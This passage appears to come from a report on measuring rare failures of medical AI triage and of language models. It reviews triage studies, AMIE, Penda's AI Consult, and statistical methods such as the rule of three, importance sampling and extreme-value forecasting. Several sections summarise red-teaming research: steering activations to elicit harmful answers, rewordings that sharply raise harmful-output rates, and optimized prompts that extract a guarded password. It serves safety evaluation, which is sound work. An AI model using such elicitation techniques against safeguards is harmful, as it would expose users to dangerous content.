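The direction of a model's errors can differ between hospitals. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models, on 1,000 American emergency patients and 580 Korean ones. The study's percentages cover all patients, most of whom were not critical, so they are not comparable with the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed.

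| Model and method | Records | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | American | 31.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | Korean | 12.8% | 35.2% |
| o3-mini, plain instructions | American | 43.4% | 7.5% |
| o3-mini, plain instructions | Korean | 18.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 40 similar past cases | American | 14.3% | 18.4% |

With plain instructions, both models under-triaged more often than they over-triaged in the American records, and over-triaged more often in the Korean ones. The labels may partly explain this difference. The American labels are nurses' first assessments, which Lee and colleagues describe as prone to mistakes, whereas experts checked the Korean labels afterwards. The two countries also use different triage scales.

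GPT-4o assigned level 1 less often than the American nurses did. This fits the critics' worry about rare events, but the totals alone don't show which patients the model missed.

Giving GPT-4o examples of 40 similar patients from the same hospital cut under-triage by more than half. Over-triage rose, but total errors fell from 43% to 33%, so the examples did more than make the model cautious. Step-by-step reasoning helped little. Lee and colleagues argue that models can't learn hospitals' triage habits in training because those habits rarely appear in public text. The improvement is consistent with this, but also with a simpler explanation, that the examples showed the model how these particular nurses used the scale.

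### A sepsis alarm with many misses and many false alarms

Hospitals used automatic alarms long before language models, and outside tests of those alarms sometimes gave poor results. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a system from Epic, a medical records software company, that hundreds of American hospitals were already using. The system, which is not a language model, calculates a sepsis risk score from the patient's record.

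The study covered 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the usual threshold, the system raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alarms were false.

A system that ranks patients badly can both miss many cases and raise many false alarms. This one gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but also raised even more false alarms.

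### Triage tools that patients used

Patients in several countries have used automatic triage tools before seeing a family doctor or nurse. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies that followed such patients forward in time and found only four. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees, not language models.

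| Country | Standard of comparison | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse's assessment | 17.2% of 877 | 29% of 877 |
| Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice | 11% of 126 | 8% of 126 |
| Canada | Physician's assessment | 2% of 581 | 27% of 281 emergency-department patients |
| United States | Emergency visits within 48 hours | 2 of 16 visits | Not reported |

Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently. The Canadian study counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. The Finnish study counted every recommendation that was less urgent than the nurse's, but rated 97.6% of recommendations safe because it considered most of these differences harmless. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and estimated under-triage at 5%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 92%.

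None of the four studies attributed a serious adverse event to a tool, but the review lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four, so this is weak evidence of safety. The Finnish researchers did review 21 critical cases individually and found that no patient's safety had suffered. The Dutch researchers reported that none of their 14 under-triaged cases involved life-threatening symptoms.

These results give a rough idea of the errors that health services have accepted from earlier tools. They can't be applied to chatbots, which take free text and can respond differently to small changes in wording.

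### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of a language model talking to real patients about a possible diagnosis. It tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini models. 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw a clinician. A physician watched every chat and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or the conversation might cause harm.

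The physicians stopped none of the chats, but they stepped in during or after some of them. An early version of the paper describes three such cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version published in *The Lancet*, mentions one invented fact and clarifications in five cases. Without a supervisor, patients would not have received these clarifications.

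The study could show little about missed emergencies. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Any emergency that got past the staff would have sounded mild, which is the kind critics worry about. But no patient went on to emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to handle such cases in practice "remains unstudied". If 1 in 1,000 such patients had a hidden emergency, a group of 98 would include none about 91% of the time. None of the 98 chats was stopped for a problem of any kind, but even that result is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

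Eight weeks later, three physicians used the patients' records to decide on each final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in its full list of up to seven in 90%.

However, long lists of possible diagnoses can make patients anxious. AMIE mentioned lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility to one patient, whose clinician thought this had increased the patient's anxiety, according to TechTarget. Preventing every such case would have made the system less likely to mention serious diseases.

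Physicians who did not know the source of each answer compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cheaper. The study had 98 patients, too few to rule out a modest difference in safety. The clinicians also had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, read the medical record and, in many cases, read AMIE's chat.

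That last advantage makes accuracy harder to measure. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the standard was often the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, by Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, has a similar problem. It compares an AI system's initial advice at an online clinic with the final decisions of physicians who could see that advice. The system combined statistical models with fixed rules and was not a language model. When a physician agrees with a system after reading its answer, both may be right, or the physician may have followed the system's mistake.

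### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Language models can also check a clinician's work. Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. A green light means no concerns, yellow means optional advice, and red means a warning of possible danger that the clinician must read before continuing.

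Penda had to choose carefully what would trigger a red alert. In early tests, the tool raised one whenever the patient's history was incomplete, and this happened so often that clinicians might have begun to ignore red alerts. Penda relaxed that rule, but missing vital signs still triggered a red alert.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI-based decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed records from the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and about 29% of visits with it.

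Human error was common in these clinics, and a model that made mistakes of its own could still reduce it. But the physicians judged only written records, and the tool also encouraged clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

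*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial whose researchers were more independent. The trial assigned 103 clinicians at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

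After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the estimate because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other.

The quality of the records improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. But patients in that group did not have measurably better health, perhaps because most patients with common infections recover whatever the clinician does.

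Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. But clinicians can still fail to act on a correct warning. They followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts considered their choice about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases.

This review measured how often the tool's alarms were right. To estimate its sensitivity, the share of dangers it caught, the experts would also have had to review visits in which the light stayed green.

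Njeri, a clinician at Penda, heard an abnormal heart sound while examining an infant, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. According to Michigan Public (2026), Njeri credits AI Consult with prompting the check and says the child would otherwise have gone home. A single case cannot establish how often the tool helps in this way, but it does show that a general-purpose model can help a clinician find an uncommon condition.

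### Patients nobody checks on

When a system wrongly reassures a patient, the people running it often don't find out. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about back pain, and 100 of them have an emergency. The chatbot sends 5,000 people to hospital, including 60 of those with an emergency, and reassures the other 95,000. Researchers who look only at the people sent to hospital will find 60 emergencies, all caught by the chatbot, and calculate a sensitivity of 100% instead of 60%. If ten of the 40 missed patients later come to the same hospital and the researchers count them too, the calculated sensitivity is still 86%.

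Calling a random sample of the reassured patients would correct this in principle, but the sample would have to be very large. Only 40 of the 95,000 have an emergency, so a sample of 1,000 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

The studies of systems in use varied in how well they tracked what happened to patients. The American study in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues looked for emergency visits within 48 hours, so it would miss patients who waited longer or went to a hospital outside the records. Brodeur and colleagues checked records for eight weeks and found that the two patients who missed their appointments had come to no harm. The Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days and lost track of only 90, fewer than 1%. But 61 of the 90 were in the AI group, and the trial recorded only 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths). A few unrecorded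 events among the missing patients could have changed the comparison of serious harm between the groups.

A study also needs a group without AI to show whether a system makes care safer. A chatbot that misses 5% of emergencies could make care safer for people who would otherwise have stayed at home, but less safe for people who would otherwise have called an experienced nurse. The AMIE study had no such group, but the Kenyan trial did. In that trial, experts judged that AI Consult had caused none of the serious adverse events. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it were admitted to hospital or died.

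NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a British research centre, called the tool safe. Agweyu and colleagues use the same word in their abstract, but caution in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and does not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment.

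The researchers considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospital admissions, but decided against it because detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Even a large effect takes many patients to detect when the harm is rare. If an emergency harms 1 patient in 1,000 and a tool halves that rate, a trial needs about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if it assigns whole clinics or clinicians instead of individual patients.

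## Estimating failures too rare to show up in a test

Few systems get a trial with tens of thousands of patients, so developers and regulators often have to judge a system on a few hundred cases in which nothing went wrong. A clean record of that size puts an upper limit on how common a failure can be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

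$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step rounds $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996, to 3, so statisticians call this the rule of three. In the AMIE study, supervisors stopped none of the chats with 98 patients, so the bound is 3/98, or 3.1%.

The rule assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet later and that somebody would notice a failure. Confidence also builds slowly under the rule, since ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

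### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, prescribes acne medicines. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review its work in three stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription in advance until the system has treated 100 patients. The system then prescribes for another 400 on its own, and a physician checks its decisions weekly. From then on, a physician looks at a sample of at least 10% once a month. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at about 500 patients.)

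If the reviewers find no harmful prescriptions, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of not appearing in any of the 500 reviews. In the third stage, the reviewers would see only a 10% sample, so if each patient gets one prescription, Nolla would have to treat about 30,000 more patients before the reviewers had a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

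Nolla must also meet two conditions before each reduction in oversight, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Its prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops", which are patients it should pass to a physician because the drug is unsuitable for them. The second condition is aimed at rare dangers, but its strength depends on how many such patients turn up. If 5 of the first 100 patients were hard stops (an invented figure), a system that missed 45% of hard stops would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. With 25 hard stops among 500 patients, a system that missed 11% of them on average would have the same chance of catching all 25.

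Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that acne creams and gels carry little risk. A bound of 0.6% may well be good enough for redness and peeling, but it would be far too loose for a drug that could kill. The Utah Department of Commerce describes longer reviews for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians check 250 requests before renewal and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. They then check 1,000 after renewal and must agree on more than 99%. If they found no failures in all 1,250, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.24%. But the agreement rule would allow nine disagreements in the second stage, and it counts dangerous and trivial disagreements equally.

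Testing before launch can tighten the bound. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases resembled Utah's patients and none went wrong, the bound would be 0.03%. But reviewing a prescription cannot reveal a reaction that begins two weeks later, so Nolla depends on weekly check-ins with patients to detect those.

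### Test sets with extra emergencies

If 1 patient in 1,000 has an emergency, a random sample needs about 300,000 patients to include 300 emergencies. Researchers can instead take known emergencies from hospital records and add harmless cases for comparison. This enrichment distorts accuracy and positive predictive value, which depend on the share of emergencies in the sample, but not sensitivity or specificity.

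To correct them, researchers weight each case by its group's share of real patients divided by that group's share of the test. The table uses invented results.

| | Emergencies | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the test | 200 | 800 |
| Alarms | 180 | 40 |
| Share of the test | 20% | 80% |
| Share of real patients | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Weight of each case | 0.005 | 1.249 |
| Weighted alarms | 0.9 | 49.95 |

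In the test, 180 of 220 alarms are correct, or 82%. After reweighting, 0.9 of 50.85 alarms are correct, or 1.8%, which matches the earlier result from Bayes' rule for a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

Enrichment also lets the rule of three set a low upper limit on misses with far fewer patients. If a system caught all 200 emergencies, the rule would put its miss rate among emergencies at no more than 1.5%. With one emergency per 1,000 patients, that is at most 1.5 missed emergencies per 100,000 patients. A random sample would need 200,000 patients without a single miss to support the same claim.

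These estimates will be wrong if the emergencies in the test are easier to detect than real ones. Suppose that 80% of the patients with cauda equina syndrome in a test set have lost bladder or bowel function, because the records come from surgical wards, compared with 27% of real patients when they first seek help. If a chatbot catches 98% of these severe cases and 60% of the milder ones, its sensitivity is 90% on the test but would be 70% with the real mix. Researchers can correct for this too by reweighting the cases, provided they know the real mix and have enough mild cases to estimate how often the chatbot catches them.

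### Making a model fail more often

The same reweighting works on a model's answers. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to message $x$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Researchers draw answers from an altered model $q$ that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely it was under the original:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y).$$

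This method is called importance sampling. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one. A thousand draws from the original would contain no such answer about 90% of the time. A thousand draws from the altered model would contain about 100, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate would then be 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

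In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to five open models and 313 harmful requests, such as how to trick people into revealing their bank details. They first showed why one answer per request is too few. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely token, but 74% produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

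To build the altered model, they compared the original's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the average difference, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. Adding too large a multiple produces text the original would hardly ever write, which makes the weights erratic. So they blended the altered model with the original or switched back to the original after a set number of tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

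The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct draws but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 took 500 samples, whereas 500 direct draws would have contained no harmful answer 95% of the time. The reduction in samples was larger for rarer behaviour. In a smaller test with leading but harmless questions, it was larger for sycophancy than for invented facts, which were more common.

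Some published estimates are much lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 direct draws are too few to check them. An altered model may also rarely produce some kinds of harmful answer that the original would give, in which case the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers were harmful, which is another weak point. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers and the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, the estimate will be about 11 in 10,000. This is the same false-alarm problem as in medical screening, and drawing more samples does not fix it.

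The wording of a question can change the estimate far more than sampling error does. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated 1-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording, the estimate was 19%. A precise estimate for one patient's message could therefore be far off for another patient who describes the same pain in different words.

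The method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial chatbots. The tests also covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

### Small steps towards extreme answers

Dorman and colleagues, who presented their method at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, did not need the weights for the basic version. They studied a tiny model that writes children's stories and asked how often it writes something very hard to read. Their measure was a standard readability score, $\phi(y)$, and they sampled from a tilted version of the model's distribution:

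$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ favours harder text, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To sample from the tilted distribution, the researchers cut a finished story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that produces that distribution in the long run. They raised $\lambda$ in stages, so that each stage started close to where the last one ended. Weighting each story in proportion to $Z(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}$ then undoes the tilt. $Z(\lambda)$ is not known in advance, but the stages overlap enough to estimate it.

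Dorman and colleagues generated about 8 million stories and found text with properties that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found nothing nearly as rare. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some of the most extreme estimates substantially, so the researchers consider these estimates probably the right order of magnitude, but no more precise than that.

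Many of the least readable sampled stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a character called "Trurururu", and the model gave some of this nonsense a high probability. A high count of repeated tokens could therefore serve as a warning sign that takes little compute to check.

All of this depended on a score that changes gradually. A story can be slightly harder to read than the last one, so the sampler can move towards the extreme in small steps. A chatbot usually either sends a patient to hospital or doesn't, so researchers would have to invent a gradual substitute, such as how reassuring a reply sounds. Dorman and colleagues also used one fixed opening sentence for their main results.

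### When the rare thing is the input

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) made the input random instead. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so each input had only one possible output. They estimated how often a random input would make the model output a particular token.

The researchers used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens that came up between once in a billion inputs and once in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

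Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. The simpler one draws the token at position $i$ from

$$q_i(x_i) \;\propto\; p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $p_i$ is the token's normal probability, $s_i$ measures how much it tends to raise the target's logit, and $T$ sets the strength of the push. The other method changes one token at a time and can find combinations that work only together. It did better on the larger models.

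Importance sampling gives a useful estimate only if it finds inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tested a method that doesn't need such inputs. They recorded the model's final internal numbers for 65,536 random inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This gives 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

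Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by the recombining method. Fitting a bell curve to the model's logits was barely better than guessing the same value every time. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A developer facing a real rare failure would have no such probabilities to fit the formula to.

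They expect recombining to work better than searching when a search has practically no chance of succeeding. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a given output of a cryptographic hash function, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

The random inputs were mostly gibberish because each token was chosen independently of the others. No comparable formula exists for the probability that a patient will write a given message. A language model that imitates patients could supply one, but the estimate would then apply to the model's messages rather than to those of real patients.

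### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

Developers can test a system on real messages from past use, but on far fewer than it will receive once deployed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst messages in a small test to forecast the worst in a much larger deployment.

For each message, they first find the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the share $S(\psi)$ of messages above a high score follows

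$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ messages should lie near the point where $S = 1/n$, so

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

This means that every tenfold increase in messages multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 messages has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln p_n$ has fallen by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold increase.

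| Messages | Highest probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

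In most of these tests, the unwanted behaviour was one exact sentence, whose probability takes little computation to find. Counting any answer that contained a telltale keyword instead required drawing at least 100 answers per request. In 75% of these keyword cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would produce such an answer more than half the time.

Risk can also build up across many messages when each one is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 messages independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

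The forecast assumes that messages in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users change their habits and that attackers adapt. A chatbot tested on messages from young office workers could receive messages about very different emergencies once pensioners start using it.

### A failure that the test did not contain

Even when the source stays the same, a small test may contain no example of an important kind of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, break down the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast for the worst case:

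$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}.$$

$T$ comes from fitting a line to a few top scores. It is positive on average for nearly any realistic choice of sizes, so the method tends to overestimate the danger, which is the safer direction. $C$ comes from any curve in the tail that the straight line doesn't capture, and can have either sign. $G$ appears when the test misses a rare, severe kind of failure that occurs in deployment, and it makes the forecast too low.

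In one of their experiments, a program had to cross a small grid, and about 0.15% of the grids contained dense traps. The small test was expected to contain 0.15 trap grids and the deployment about 3, so by the Poisson formula the test would contain none 86% of the time, while the deployment would contain at least one 95% of the time. A line fitted to ten trap-free grids gives no information about traps.

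In one illustration of how large the error can be, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a few rare prompts were optimized to extract it. For one password, the forecast corresponds to a 35% chance that the worst of about 2,000 prompts would succeed, but the actual figure was 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found that real conversations have tails of very different shapes depending on the measure, so no single correction would suit them all. They propose training the model until its failures become easier to forecast. On the password task, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But the training data included examples of the rare attacks, so a developer who had never seen that kind of failure could not have used the method against it.

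### Ordinary answers to unusual patients

Most of these methods estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a known message, but a missed emergency is often a common answer to a rare case. For example, "This is probably a muscle strain, so rest and see a doctor if it hasn't improved in a few weeks" is a common answer that is right for nearly everyone with back pain but dangerously wrong for a patient with cauda equina syndrome.

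Two people could type the same sentence about their backs even if only one of them needs surgery. A judge that reads the conversation cannot tell which one does, so the label for whether the answer was harmful has to come from what happened later, such as a scan or an operation.

Once researchers have labelled messages, estimating the miss rate is simple. For $m$ emergencies that represent those in real use, it is the average of the chances $p_i$ that the chatbot wrongly reassures patient $i$:

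$$\text{miss rate} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i.$$

Importance sampling helps with patients whose $p_i$ is tiny, but it adds little for those who contribute most to the average. ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of the asthma case with no test results in 15 of 16 answers. A few ordinary draws are enough to find a failure that frequent, so the hard part was including the case in the test.

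Sampling more answers per patient cannot make up for testing too few patients. A chatbot that handled 20 emergencies perfectly in a million answers each could still consistently fail on up to 14% of emergencies, because the sample size is 20 patients, not 20 million answers.

To collect more cases, researchers could start from confirmed diagnoses in hospital records and trace what each patient first told a nurse, a doctor or a chatbot. This is much cheaper than following hundreds of thousands of people with back pain, though it leaves out patients who never received the right diagnosis. The rule of three also applies to kinds of emergency. If a pattern of symptoms accounts for 3% of emergencies, a collection of 100 emergencies has about a 95% chance of including at least one patient with that pattern. Measuring how well a chatbot handles the pattern would take many more such patients.

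## Trials of corrections to training and scoring

Developers who find that a system misses too many emergencies can retrain it to give rare cases more weight, or keep the model and change how its scores become alarms. Higher sensitivity alone does not show that either change worked, because a system that raises an alarm for everyone catches every emergency.

The usual check is the detection curve, or ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, with one point for each possible threshold. Lowering the threshold moves a system along its curve, so it catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. A better system has a higher curve, so it catches more emergencies for the same number of false alarms. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case.

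### Oversampling and class weights

The oldest remedies make rare cases count for more in training. Oversampling copies each emergency $w$ times, while class weighting multiplies its penalty by $w$. Both lead to the same average penalty. For patients with a true risk $q$, to whom the model gives a probability $p$, that average is

$$-w\,q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum:

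$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Giving each emergency case a weight of $w$ in training multiplies the predicted odds of an emergency by $w$ for every patient. For example, if 100 of 10,000 patients have an emergency, a weight of 99 gives emergencies and non-emergencies equal total weight, and it multiplies each patient's predicted odds by 99.

| Warning signs | Patients | Emergencies | True risk | Probability after weighting |
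|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 9% |
| One | 1,800 | 36 | 2% | 67% |
| Several | 200 | 56 | 28% | 97% |

With a 50% threshold, the unweighted model flags nobody. The weighted model flags everyone with at least one warning sign, which raises sensitivity from 0% to 92%. But a 1% threshold on the unweighted probabilities would flag the same 2,000 patients, so the weighting only changed the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. It did this by raising the predicted probability to 67% for patients whose risk is 2%. The weighted probabilities are too high to use as risk estimates until their odds are divided by 99.

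A real model is never exactly at the optimum, so weighting could also change what it learns. Tests on medical risk models have mostly found harm. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found that such corrections made the probabilities from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, much less accurate. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning* extended the test to other methods. In every simulated scenario, models without a correction were calibrated at least as well as models with one. The corrected models overestimated risk, and recalibration could not always fix them.

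The simplest correction is to divide the odds by a known factor. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tested such a correction in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The correction generally improved calibration, which was very poor without it.

### Focal loss and logit adjustment

Focal loss gives extra weight to difficult cases, whichever class they belong to. Computer-vision researchers introduced it in 2017 for finding objects in photographs, where background vastly outnumbers objects. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the penalty is

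$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, an answer to which the model already assigns 90% probability counts a tenth as much as usual, and one to which it assigns 10% counts nine-tenths as much. This weighting also distorts the model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with a true risk of 1%, the penalty is lowest when the model states a risk of about 7%. But a true risk of 50% stays at 50%, so a perfectly trained model would flag the same patients at a 50% threshold as before. Any gain in sensitivity at that threshold has to come from learning the hard cases better.

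Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from a weakness of class weights. A large neural network can often fit its training examples almost perfectly, and multiplying a penalty of zero by 99 still gives zero. They instead correct the logits. If $f_y$ is the logit for class $y$ and $\pi_y$ is that class's share of the training data, the system picks the class with the highest

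$$f_y - \tau\log\pi_y.$$

With $\tau = 1$, this divides each probability by the class's frequency. Developers can apply the formula to a finished model or build the same offset into training, with the penalty

$$-\log\frac{e^{f_y+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{f_k+\tau\log\pi_k}}.$$

Menon and colleagues warn against doing both, since that would correct for the same imbalance twice.

They tested the two versions on photo collections in which some classes are far more common than others. The table gives the balanced error, which averages the error rates of all classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

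| Collection | Standard training | Adjusted afterwards | Adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

Adjusting a network after training, which teaches it nothing new, achieved between 61% and 94% of the improvement that came from adjusting it during training. Most of the gain therefore came from allowing more errors on common classes in exchange for fewer on rare ones.

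Developers can overcorrect for rare classes. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an experiment on CIFAR-100 that added balanced sampling to logit adjustment. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy also fell.

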